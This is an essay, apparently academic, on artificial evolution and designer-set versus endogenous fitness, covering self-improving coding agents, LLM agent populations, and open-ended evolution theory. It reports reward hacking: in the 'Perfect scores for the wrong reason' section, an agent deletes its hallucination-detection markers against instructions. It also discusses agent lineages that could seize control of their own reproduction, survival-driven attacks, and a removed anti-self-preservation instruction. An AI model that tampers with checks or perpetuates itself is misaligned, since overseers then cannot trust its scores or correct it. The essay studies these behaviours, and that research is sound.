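The chance that the system samples agent *i* depends on its score α*ᵢ*, the share of tasks it solves, and on *n*ᵢ, the number of its working children:

*w*ᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α*ᵢ* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*ᵢ)

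*p*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ / Σ*w*ⱼ

The first factor rises steeply for scores around 0.5, and the second directs the search towards agents that have had few children. In an archive of three agents, the formula might give these chances:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of being sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 0.100 | 25% |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.269 | 69% |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.024 | 6% |

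A has the best score, but the system is more likely to choose B. Even C can be chosen, so a lineage can recover from a change that lowers its score. The best agent's lineage included two such changes, at iterations 4 and 56.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python software, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also tested three simpler versions of the system.

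| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always uses the best agent as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents had better editing tools, made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose among them.

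Much of this gain did not depend on self-improvement. When the starting agent made every change, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full system. Removing the archive eliminated almost the entire gain. The agents did become better at modifying themselves, however, since 51% of the children in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent did all the editing. A run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, roughly twice as much as a run without self-improvement or one without an archive. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%, so the exact differences between versions are uncertain.

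"Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" concludes that the improvements carry over to other language models. This is true of the agent evolved on SWE-bench, which solved 59.5% of tasks with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot solved only 36.8% with that model, compared with 35.6% for the starting agent.

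### Perfect scores for the wrong reason

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that no longer invented tool results. The underlying model sometimes wrote that it had run a test and the test had passed, when it had run nothing. The agent's code recorded special markers whenever it used a tool, and the evaluator counted a hallucination if these markers appeared in the model's own text.

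Within 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 out of 2 by detecting and removing invented results. Another scored 2 after two modifications in its lineage by deleting the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The evaluator could then no longer detect any hallucinations. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that agents cheated this way more often when the code was visible.

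Unlike the GenProg program that deleted the answer files, the agent that deleted its markers raised only its own score, and its children would inherit the change. Selection can therefore spread this kind of cheating, but only through the designer's score.

Visible test cases can mislead the search even without deliberate cheating. Ai and colleagues had three systems evolve programs that filter noise from signals, with the evaluator's code either visible or hidden. Making the code visible raised scores by an average of 0.093 on the original test cases but only 0.009 on new kinds of signal. With the code visible, EvoTrias scored 0.803 rather than 0.733 on the original cases, but 0.721 rather than 0.741 on the new signals. Pelleriti and colleagues found a similar gap in one programming contest, where one system, ShinkaEvolve, improved its score on the public tests but lost 1,610 rating points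 on the private ones.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, analyse mathematically what happens when agents generate variants of themselves and keep the best according to a mistaken evaluator. In their model, one of two actions succeeds in each generation, and only individuals that chose it reproduce. If the first action succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest when a share *f* = *p* of its members choose it. Otherwise its expected logarithmic growth falls short by

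*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

Suppose that *p* is 0.6 but the evaluator assumes 0.9. A lineage that starts at *f* = 0.5 loses about 0.02 per generation, so it grows about 2% less than it could. If it follows the evaluator to *f* = 0.9, it loses about 0.31, or 27% of its possible growth, even though its measured performance improved throughout. Lo and Zhao prove that generating more variants only makes the lineage approach the wrong target faster. Natural selection on actual outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly, but a system that selects only by the evaluator's score has no such correction.

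### What the agents control

An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine controls its tools, its prompts and the way it edits a child's code, but not the benchmark, the archive, the sampling formula, the language model or the step that proposes improvements. In Taylor's terms, variation is partly intrinsic, because agents can evolve better ways of producing variants, while evaluation is extrinsic. This is why Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, regards the system as a form of breeding.

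The formula still allows natural selection in one way. Suppose that agents P and Q both score 0.4 and the system samples each of them twice. P makes cautious changes and both its children work, while Q makes bold ones and only one child works. If all the children score the same as their parents, P's family now has 61% of the two families' combined chance of being sampled next. The formula penalizes P for having children, but those children start with no penalty. Caution could therefore spread without improving any score, as useless code did in genetic programming. Selection on benchmark scores would counter this wherever bold changes raised scores.

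Later systems changed how the designer's rule treats descendants and how much of the system agents can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by the productivity of a clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the step that proposes improvements part of the agent's own code, so agents could edit it. In their main experiments, they kept the evaluator, the tasks, the language model and the method of choosing parents fixed, partly to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation.

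They also ran an experiment in which the newest agent in the archive chose the parents, using code it had inherited and could rewrite for its children. Across two tasks, the best agents averaged 0.491 on test problems, compared with 0.428 when the system chose parents at random and 0.532 when it used a formula much like the earlier one. None of these differences was statistically significant. In every run, the agents replaced random choice with rules that favoured high scorers but gave a bonus to agents with few children.

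Such a design could let a lineage keep control of reproduction. If an agent's rule were always to choose itself as the parent, its child would inherit that rule, become the newest agent and choose itself too. The lineage would continue whatever its scores, as long as its children worked. The agents wrote sensible search rules instead, probably because the language model had learned such rules from human work. Random mutation would not protect against self-selection in this way, and neither would a model that had learned to favour its own lineage.

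Letting agents direct the search may not help engineers. Ai and colleagues compared their fixed program for choosing parents and recording lessons with a version in which the coding agent did both itself. On the signal task, the agent's version scored 0.639, compared with 0.760 for the fixed program, and cost more.

### Judges trained on human text

Some qualities, such as whether a poem is good, are hard to score with an ordinary program. In Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback, which Herbie Bradley and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model writes variations on texts, rates their quality and sorts them by attributes such as tone. The system then keeps the best text of each kind. OMNI, from the same year, uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, and trains an agent on the interesting tasks that are also learnable. ASAL (2024) searches for artificial-life simulations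 with a model trained on images and text. It can look for simulations that match a description or that keep producing images that are new in the model's representation.

When a language model judges which variants are interesting, fitness is still designer-specified, although the designer only partly knows the specification. The designer chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides how its judgements are used. But the criteria for what is interesting come from patterns in an enormous amount of human writing and pictures rather than from rules the designer wrote, and the designer may be unable to predict the judgements. The model's role resembles that of the viewer who bred Sims's pictures. A frozen model is in one way more consistent than that viewer, because its criteria do not change during a run unless the designer's program gives it new examples or instructions.

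A judge can also evolve. The best agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine inherited code that used a language model to choose among their own solutions. The benchmark selected among the agents, so lineages that chose solutions poorly were at a disadvantage. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues evolved agents to judge research papers by predicting whether conferences had accepted them. The agents' median accuracy on new papers reached 71%, compared with 63% for a reviewer designed by hand.

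One lineage shows how such a judge can become too lenient. An agent in generation 55 judged papers with 63% accuracy but accepted only a quarter of them. Later agents softened its instructions with phrases such as "critical yet fair". By generation 66, the reviewer accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy had fallen to 52%. The next agent could compare the verdicts with real decisions, so it detected the problem and wrote stricter criteria.

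If the judges' own verdicts had determined which agents reproduced, nothing would have penalized leniency. Lineages that approved of their own offspring would have spread, and the standard would have evolved along with the candidates. Peahens' inherited mate preferences similarly evolve along with peacocks' traits, although peacocks also have to survive. Rewriting the judge therefore makes fitness endogenous only when the judge's decisions affect copying and no fixed outside test overrules them.

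### Core War against earlier winners

Kumar and colleagues kept an ordinary program as the judge but made its standard change over time. They used Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 instructions, and take turns to execute one instruction each. They can overwrite each other's code, and a warrior dies when all its processes have crashed. In a battle of *N* warriors lasting *T* steps, warrior *i* scores

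*F*ᵢ = Σₜ (*N*/*T*) × *A*ᵢ(*t*) / Σⱼ*A*ⱼ(*t*)

where *A*ᵢ(*t*) is 1 while the warrior is alive and 0 afterwards. The survivors at each step thus share a fixed amount. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the other scores 1.5. A warrior gains both by surviving and by killing its rivals.

The language model GPT-4.1 mini first evolved warriors against fixed opponents. A warrior that the model wrote without evolution beat 1.7% of 294 human-designed warriors on average. The model then evolved a specialist against each of the 294, and 89.1% of the human-designed warriors lost to at least one specialist. But the average specialist beat or drew with only 27.9% of them, so most had adapted narrowly to a single opponent.

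In the full method, called Digital Red Queen, each round evolves a new warrior against the winners of earlier rounds. Across 96 runs, the warriors became better on average against human-designed warriors they had not faced before, and one of the strongest beat 80% of them. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained as different as before. This convergence was weak and was visible only in statistics over many runs.

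Testing each new warrior against up to ten earlier winners, instead of only the latest, also reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%. The new warrior adapted to these earlier winners, which never changed in response. Each added opponent made up a smaller part of the test, so the standard changed less and less.

Some warriors in Digital Red Queen copy themselves through the memory during a battle, much as Tierra's programs do, but only as a tactic for winning. The copies do not carry over to the next battle. A warrior has descendants only if the software stores its source code and gives it to the language model to rewrite.

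## Populations of language-model agents that must survive

In AlphaEvolve and Digital Red Queen, a language model writes the candidates but is not one of them. In other experiments, the population consists of language-model agents. Each agent must earn enough money or energy to keep running, and the software shuts it down if it doesn't. This looks more like natural selection than selecting by benchmark score does, but it leads to evolution only if successful agents pass something on to new ones.

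### A market that replaces bankrupt agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) studied populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for payment. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions the model reads before each question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

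An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but it paid one unit for every token, or fragment of text, that it wrote. Each round ended with these steps:

1. The program removed every agent whose balance had fallen below zero.
2. For each vacancy, it ranked the survivors by their average profit per round and picked one of the top five at random as the parent.
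3. Claude rewrote the parent's prompt, with instructions to vary it.
4. A new agent started with the rewritten prompt and 1,000 units.

Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had information about how the market paid. The agents had no memory and received no feedback on whether their answers were right, so no agent could work out how to avoid bankruptcy. The population could adapt only because the program kept and copied some prompts more than others.

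The two markets were about equally harsh at first. The average agent in the first market answered 37% of questions correctly and lost 0.63 × 500 − 100 = 215 units per round. The average agent in the second wrote 309 tokens per question and lost 209 units per round. At either rate, an agent would go bankrupt in the fifth round. To break even, it had to answer 80% of questions correctly in the first market, or write no more than 100 tokens per question in the second.

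Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran ten neutral populations without payments or bankruptcies. In each round of these runs, the program replaced two random agents with rewritten copies of other random agents.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
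| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents inherited prompts written in ordinary English, so the researchers could read what had evolved. Prompts from the first market contained advice such as "Double-check your calculations", while those from the second contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

### Why accuracy fell when nobody had priced it

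The second market charged only for tokens, yet accuracy collapsed. Biologists call two traits correlated when selection on one also changes the other because they share a mechanism. Token use and accuracy are linked in this way because the model calculates more reliably when it writes out its intermediate steps, so a prompt that forbids those steps saves tokens but produces wrong answers.

The standard equation for such cases gives the change in the average of trait 2 over one generation:

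Δ*z*₂ = *G*₂₁β₁ + *G*₂₂β₂

The β terms measure how strongly selection acts directly on each trait. *G*₂₂ is the inherited variation in trait 2, and *G*₂₁ measures how much the two traits' inherited values vary together. If trait 2 is accuracy and the market does not select on it, β₂ is zero, but selection on trait 1 still changes accuracy whenever *G*₂₁ is not zero. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was still 0.78 in the neutral populations, so it came from the model and not from the markets.

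The neutral populations also reveal a bias in the mutations. Their accuracy rose by 29 points without selection, perhaps because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant, but it is too large to ignore because it is about half the 57-point rise in the first market. Final accuracy was still significantly higher in that market than in the neutral populations, but final token use was not. The comparison may even understate the effect of selection, because the first market replaced only 0.74 agents per round on average, while the neutral populations replaced two, so the bias had fewer chances to build up in the market.

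The fall in the second market is stronger evidence of selection, because it went against the bias. Eight of the ten populations there came to descend from a single founder, and none of the neutral populations did. The average agent was still losing 60 units in the last round, so agents kept going bankrupt and members of the successful lineage kept replacing them.

Other work on language-model mutations also struggles to separate selection from bias. Pilgrim and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in which agents played a donation game for ten generations and the better-performing half survived each generation. Populations based on one Claude model became more cooperative, but the experiment had no neutral control, so the rewriting of strategies alone might have caused this. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) isolates this bias in evolved programs. It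 follows chains of 300 changes by a language model and accepts every valid one, so selection cannot explain how the chains converge.

### Profit as a fitness function

In the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, the program calculates each agent's profit by a formula the researchers wrote, either 100 minus the fine or 100 minus the tokens. It then ranks the agents by profit and breeds from the top five, which is truncation selection on a score. Pilgrim and colleagues nevertheless say that selection in their experiment emerges from the market, and they contrast it with algorithms that optimize prompts for a specified fitness function.

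Bankruptcy is an absolute limit, like those in Mattiussi and Floreano's amplifier example, but it applies to the same designer-written score.

The experiment also lacks the interactions that make success in a real market depend on competitors. Customers do not switch between agents, prices do not respond to supply, and agents cannot trade or communicate. An agent's income depends only on its own answers, and other agents affect it only through the ranking of potential parents. Prompts cannot evolve to change the prices or the copying rule. Pilgrim and colleagues describe the design better in their discussion of limitations, as "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function".

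The result still matters for people who deploy agents, since a company that pays by the token and never checks the answers could create the same selection without thinking of it as a score. The collapse depended on there being no charge at all for inaccuracy. If a market imposed both charges, the average agent that evolved under the fine would lose 373 units per round, while the average agent that evolved under the token charge would lose 510. The market would therefore favour the accurate agents, although the researchers have not tested this.

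### What a language model can pass on

In the market, agents inherit a prompt while the underlying model stays the same. Hintze asked whether the model itself could reproduce and evolve. That study used several modes of reproduction, and the populations that learned to copy their weights without mutation came from one of them.

| Mode | What the child inherits | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
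| Exact copy of the weights | All the weights | None | Reproduces but cannot evolve |
| Inherited text, with a new model trained from it each generation | The text | Errors in reproducing the text | Selection improves copying |
| Mutated copy of the weights | The altered weights | Random changes to the weights | Dies out, stops mutating or adapts slightly |
| Teaching | The text and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in reproducing the text | Copies the text well but the knowledge poorly |
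| Copy of the weights, then further training | The weights and a body of training text | Changes to the training text | Not tested |

Copying a file of weights is the way for an agent to reproduce that requires the fewest resources and is most relevant to large models, but it produces no variation for selection to act on. If every copy is identical, some may run longer or in more places than others, but their descendants will be no better at doing so.

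The second mode supplies variation. Hintze used models far smaller than a useful chatbot and deliberately started with a poor replicator, which copied itself exactly only about 5.5% of the time. Each of 100 organisms received the same computing budget, used part of it to train itself and used the rest to produce offspring. The program drew the next generation at random from all the offspring without ranking them, so an organism could gain an advantage only by producing more offspring or more that worked.

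At first most organisms failed, and in some early generations only 7 to 12 of the 100 could reproduce. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for this improvement, and every working organism in the last generation carried both. The designer set the budget, but fitness in this population was largely endogenous.

In an earlier population, Hintze replaced actual reproductive success with a score, letting organisms become parents in proportion to how fast they replicated. The score left out whether the offspring worked, although speed had seemed a reasonable measure of fitness. A mutant that hardly trained its model replicated extremely fast, and in generation 17 it took 99 of the 100 places for parents. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population was extinct one generation later.

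Hintze then followed single lineages that carried extra content, using a score to choose the fittest child at each step. In one lineage, the score depended only on a controller for the block-catching task, and the controller became perfect after 107 steps. In another, a story that the organisms copied but never used lost words and shrank by 40% in 300 steps. In a third, 26 of 100 stored facts mutated, and the model could then answer only 84 of the questions about the facts. Knowledge that does not help a lineage reproduce can therefore decay even while the lineage still copies itself reliably.

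As exact copies became more common, the mutation rate fell, from errors in about 94% of offspring to errors in 8%. In living things, random drift and the resources that accurate copying requires keep mutation rates above zero. Language models have no such lower limit, as the populations that stopped mutating showed, so Hintze concludes that evolution in these replicators may limit itself.

### Why large models do not reproduce by teaching

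A text short enough for a model to pass on cannot contain everything a large model has learned, so in the fourth mode the child also learns from its parent's output. Hintze tested this mode with a real but small language model of 0.6 billion parameters, pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens.

After learning from roughly two billion tokens of its parent's output, the child reproduced the inherited text almost perfectly. But on standard tests it had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. It lost the most on material unlike what the parent tended to write. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at about 41% of the parent's advantage, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so the limit is uncertain. Each further generation would probably lose more.

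Computing time is a firmer obstacle. Hintze estimates that teaching one generation of 100 children, each a very small model given ten billion tokens, would take about four and a half years on a consumer graphics card, and evolution needs many generations. Hintze calls this infeasible for now but notes that cheaper hardware and better algorithms may change that.

The untested fifth mode avoids much of this burden, because a child would start with all of its parent's weights and then learn something new. Hintze would call this Lamarckian self-modification rather than Darwinian evolution. But Lewontin's conditions allow learned traits to be inherited, which population-based training already relies on, so a population of such copies could still evolve.

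### Paying to stay alive

In three projects, agents must spend resources to keep running in environments more complex than an arithmetic market. *TerraLingua* (2026) puts language-model agents in a simulated world with food. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) puts five models in a shared economy of paid jobs. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) lets six agents act on the internet with real budgets.

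| | TerraLingua | Energy Society | OpenLife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running | One unit of energy per step | Energy for every token | Money for every call to the model |
| When the budget runs out | The agent dies | The agent stops until another donates energy | Death by design, but an allowance now prevents it |
| How new agents arise | A parent spends energy on a child | They do not | The researchers set them up |
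| What they inherit | Mutated personality traits | Nothing | Nothing from another agent |

Only TerraLingua has inheritance between agents. Its agents live for at most 100 steps and die sooner if they run out of food. Each has scores for eight personality traits, such as openness, dominance and fertility, which the program writes into the agent's prompt. A child inherits its parent's scores, but the program changes each one with a probability of one half.

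TerraLingua calls the evolution of these traits extrinsic, using Taylor's term, because its simulator hard-codes variation and selection. The term fits the variation, but selection is mostly endogenous, as in PolyWorld, because the simulator does not rank the agents, and an agent's number of children depends on whether it finds food and decides to reproduce. There is little evidence that this selection produced adaptation, since the main results concern what the agents wrote and how they cooperated, not how their inherited traits changed. Removing the personality traits did not change the average complexity of the agents' writings.

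Those writings may evolve too. Agents can leave texts in the world that others read and revise, even after the original authors have died. Survival guides grew as later agents combined earlier notes. A language model traced the texts' ancestry, and the longest line of descent it found averaged 175 texts per run. When agents could not see existing texts, the longest line still averaged 51, so some of the apparent ancestry must come from agents' memories, their messages or mistaken attribution. Even genuine descent would not establish selection, which requires that some texts are reused more than others because of features they pass on.

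The researchers' instructions affected survival far more visibly than inheritance did. With the usual prompt, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average. When the prompt encouraged agents to create and innovate, they wrote more but neglected food and reproduction, and populations lasted 108 steps, slightly longer than one full life. Every agent received this same instruction and it never mutated, so no lineage could lose it.

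### Changed behaviour without descendants

Agents in the Energy Society do not reproduce. Each response uses 0.015 × tokens × √size units, where size is the model's parameter count in billions. A 1,000-token response therefore uses about 30 units for a 4-billion-parameter model and about 45 for a 9-billion-parameter model. Agents gain 200 to 800 units by answering examination questions correctly, and each run lasts 30 rounds.

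When Hansen and colleagues told every agent to maximize its own energy, the three smaller models survived to the end of all five runs. The two larger ones always ran out of energy, after 14 and 5 rounds on average. This is differential survival, but the smaller models did not fill the vacant places with copies of themselves.

Agents never donated energy under the selfish instruction, but when the instruction was to maximize the group's total energy, one small model spent 29% of its actions on donations. Most donations went to revive the larger models, and some donors ran out of energy as a result. The agents also learned from experience. Those with the selfish instruction chose hard questions 57% of the time when they had no record of earlier rounds, and 38% of the time when they could see how past attempts had gone.

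None of this is evolution, because the same five models would behave as before if the researchers restored the old instruction or erased the record. In the arithmetic market, by contrast, the success of an agent's ancestors changed the prompt it inherited. An agent with a prompt requiring silence would presumably stay silent in a market that fines mistakes, at least until it went bankrupt.

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), agents also responded to their circumstances. Attacks made up 9–14% of actions when agents faced moderate pressure to survive, but disappeared when all of them survived and competed for mates instead. The study attributes this to what the language model had learned in training, which it calls "genetic memory". The term is misleading if all the agents run on the same model, because training then gives them no inherited differences for selection to act on.

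Reproduction alone is not enough for a population to evolve by selection. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents in a simulated world could reproduce once they had 150 units of energy. Most did so near that minimum, while others saved more energy first, although all had started with identical prompts. The population grew exponentially over 200 steps, with hardly any deaths. For saving to evolve, savers' offspring would have to be savers too, and saving would have to affect how many descendants they left.

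OpenLife's agents operate under the conditions closest to ordinary commerce. They can write, publish and trade online, and they keep files that describe who they are and how they should act. An agent rereads these files each time it wakes and can rewrite them. These edits are a form of learning rather than selection, because no alternative versions compete. Even if each waking is regarded as a new generation, an agent has only one successor at a time.

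During the first twelve weeks, the agents' independent writing became easier to tell apart, and they started far more activities on their own. Meanwhile, Masumori and colleagues removed an instruction against pursuing self-preservation and told the agents that they were artificial life. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these changes from behaviour that emerged by itself.

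Each agent was supposed to survive on a starting balance of $600 and whatever it could earn, but none earned enough. From 9 May 2026, the researchers gave an allowance of $15 a day, which removed the pressure to earn a living because an agent that sold nothing would survive as long as one that made sales. The first income that an agent earned for itself was $5 in June, when a stranger bought a collection of its essays.

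## Whether open-ended evolution requires endogenous fitness

Many researchers who built worlds without a score hoped for open-ended evolution, in which a population keeps producing new adaptive forms. Taylor names Packard and Miconi among those who have argued that avoiding an explicit fitness function is a key ingredient. This could mean that endogenous fitness is necessary for open-ended evolution, a claim that one open-ended system governed only by a designer's score would refute. It could also mean that endogenous fitness is sufficient, in which case one system that has it but stagnates would be a counterexample.

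Both tests require a way to recognize open-endedness. In *Open-Ended Evolution*, Taylor, Bedau and colleagues report on a 2015 workshop in York whose participants separated the observable signs of open-endedness from the mechanisms that might explain them. The signs include continual new adaptations, growing complexity, and repeated transitions like the one from single cells to multicellular bodies. Without this separation, one could define open-ended evolution as evolution without a score, and the claim that it requires endogenous fitness would be true by definition.

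At the workshop, Channon pointed out that the simplest of these signs is easy to produce. If selection favours longer strings of bits and the strings can always grow, new adaptive traits will keep evolving. A programmer can write a fitness function that rewards length in one line, so open-endedness in the loosest sense does not require endogenous fitness. Channon therefore also requires a sustained increase in accumulated adaptive success.

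### Why a score might bring evolution to a halt

Taylor argues that if individuals do not interact and the program always evaluates them the same way, they evolve until no available mutation improves them, and then adaptation stops. In Counting Ones, for example, a population cannot improve once every string is all ones. Packard's intrinsic adaptation avoids this because the evolving parts can keep changing what success requires.

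In a passage that Taylor quotes, Ray argues that natural selection is more creative than artificial selection because creatures under artificial selection cannot "invent their own fitness functions". He says that creatures evolving freely will find ways to exploit each other that no designer would think of. Tierra's parasites are an example, although self-copying does not guarantee new kinds of interaction.

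These arguments are good reasons to keep changing the conditions for success, but they do not show that the organisms must cause the change. A designer could also write a rule that keeps changing the task.

Channon and Damper connect natural selection more closely with novelty. They argue that natural selection must explain any trait the designer did not specify, but to reach this conclusion they assume that a score can favour only what the designer specified. They accept that new traits can emerge in a system with a score, but deny that the score can produce them.

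This argument is either circular or rests on a false premise, depending on what "specified" means. If a trait is specified whenever the score rewards it, even if the designer never thought of it, then Sims specified falling over when he rewarded speed, and "natural selection" means only whatever selection the score does not account for. The conclusion then follows from the definitions, and the argument gives no reason why a score could not keep rewarding new traits indefinitely. If a trait is specified only when the designer had it in mind, then the premise is false, because Sims's score selected for falling over even though he did not specify it.

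The argument seems to depend on both meanings. Channon and Damper call a behaviour emergent if observers must revise their model of the system to keep up with it, so their definition depends on what people expected. Their premise, however, is true only of what the score rewards. They also overlook traits that spread without selection, either by chance or because some variants arise more often than others. This may have happened when Claude rewrote prompts in populations that had no market.

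Despite these objections, endogenous fitness remains a promising source of variety, though not necessarily the only one. In a shared world, selection can act on any trait that affects survival or reproduction, whereas a score for speed can favour only traits that affect speed.

### Rewarding whatever is new

Novelty search is a possible counterexample to the claim of necessity, because it uses a designer's score to seek new behaviour. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, define the novelty of an individual *x* as its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries:

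ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the *i*th most similar behaviour, and the designer chooses the distance measure. If *k* is 3 and the nearest behaviours are at distances 1, 2 and 3, the individual scores 2. An individual whose nearest behaviours are at distances 8, 9 and 10 scores 9 and is more likely to reproduce. If its offspring behave as it did, they crowd the same region and score lower, so the score is a form of frequency-dependent fitness.

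Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. They selected networks by how novel the robot's final position was, by how close it was to the goal, or at random. The table shows how many runs solved each maze.

| Maze | Closeness to the goal | Novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
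| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

In the hard maze, robots selected for closeness to the goal got stuck in dead ends near it. Novelty search rewarded robots for ending up anywhere new, including places that were farther from the goal but on the way to it. When the maze had no outer walls, novelty search also rewarded robots for wandering outside it.

The neural networks start small and can grow. Once the simple behaviours are no longer new, only more complex ones earn high scores. Lehman and Stanley therefore present novelty search as a form of open-ended evolution, but acknowledge that the more common definition requires a continuing supply of adaptive traits. Novelty search could meet that definition if every new behaviour counted as adaptive because the program copies it for being new, but "adaptive" would then add nothing to "new".

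### Inventing the problems as well as the solutions

POET, an algorithm that Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, has a better claim to produce adaptations, because it invents tasks and also trains agents to master them. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, each task is a two-dimensional obstacle course for a two-legged walker. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. It alters existing courses to create new ones, with features such as gaps, stumps and rough ground.
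2. It keeps new courses that seem hard enough to be challenging but easy enough for a walker to improve on.
3. It trains a separate neural network for each course, using an evolution strategy.
4. It periodically tries networks on other courses, and transfers a network if it does better there.

Unlike Brant and Stanley's maze experiment, POET can keep a course that no walker can yet complete, if training seems likely to help. Difficulty can therefore increase more directly than through drift among mazes that agents can already solve.

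A single run produced many different courses and walkers that could handle them. Training from scratch on some of the hardest courses failed, and so did a curriculum that led directly to them. Transfers were essential because a skill learned on one course was sometimes what another required. According to *Enhanced POET* (2020), however, the original algorithm still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimization.

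POET kept producing new adaptations under rules that its designers wrote. They specified how to score walking, how courses could vary and which courses to keep, and the software did all the copying.

### The reply that something remains fixed

Those who think endogenous fitness is necessary can reply that neither novelty search nor POET is truly open-ended, because each depends on something fixed. Taylor notes that novelty search still has an extrinsic evaluation function, which includes the method of calculating novelty. Taylor and colleagues add that novelty search generates new adaptations "by design", and that designers must choose the distance measure as carefully as they would an ordinary score. POET can continue only as long as its range of courses and its computing power allow. Its designers argue that no amount of coevolution on a fixed task will lead to an AI that writes poetry,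 and that even the reward function must eventually change.

The objection to a fixed domain, if correct, would also rule out open-ended evolution with endogenous fitness. Tierra has a fixed instruction set, Geb has five built-in actions, and the laws of physics did not change while life evolved on Earth.

The objection to a fixed measure is stronger, because a measure based on where a robot stops gives no credit for a new way of moving that ends in the same place. In one test, Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into four squares and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. The search still solved the maze, but it could distinguish at most four behaviours. In a shared world, nobody has to list in advance which differences count. This advantage matters less in worlds where creatures have few possible actions, and so few new ways to succeed.

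Neither experiment ran indefinitely, so neither strictly refutes the claim that open-ended evolution requires endogenous fitness. But no finite run could establish unlimited novelty in a world with endogenous fitness either. The biosphere is the best example of long-lasting novelty, but it differs from these programs in size, age and chemistry as well as in having no score, so it cannot establish that the lack of a score is what matters.

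### Natural selection can also stagnate

The claim that endogenous fitness is sufficient for open-ended evolution is easier to test. Fitness in Tierra was largely endogenous, yet every run reached stasis. In 1970, Michael Conrad and Howard Pattee had already concluded from a simulated ecosystem that variation and natural selection were not necessarily enough. Taylor and colleagues also describe Steen Rasmussen's work on protocells, minimal chemical systems that could reproduce. In simulations of his design, evolution only optimized the protocells' metabolic rate.

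Geb is a more favourable case because it passes a statistical test for open-ended evolution, though its later behaviours are hard to identify. Some participants in York thought other artificial worlds might also be open-ended if they were larger or ran for longer. That would support only the weaker claim that endogenous fitness is sufficient given enough space and time. Taylor thinks the design of these worlds is a more fundamental problem than their scale.

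### Taylor's three kinds of open-endedness

Building on work by Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues, Taylor distinguishes three kinds of novelty to explain what else a world might need. Each kind is defined relative to an observer's model of the system and to a meta-model, which contains the general concepts used to build the model.

| Kind | What the new form requires | Example among simulated creatures |
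|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | No change to the model | Limbs of a new length |
| Expansive | A change to the model, using existing concepts | Legs in a world where creatures had moved like snakes |
| Transformational | A new concept | Flight in a world where creatures had moved only on the ground |

Evolution is open-ended in one of these ways if it keeps producing adaptive novelties of the corresponding kind. Even exploratory open-endedness can last a very long time. For example, there are about 10⁹⁰ different 300-bit strings, far more than any population could try.

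Taylor then asks how organisms can keep evolution going by affecting the generation of bodies, their evaluation, or reproduction. Better copying or a more flexible way of building bodies can free a population from a local optimum, but adaptation still stops once every individual is as good as a fixed evaluation allows. To prevent this, organisms have to keep changing the conditions under which they succeed, for instance through arms races or by altering their surroundings. These processes move a population around a space of possible organisms without enlarging it. Taylor therefore concludes that how selection works matters only for exploratory open-endedness.

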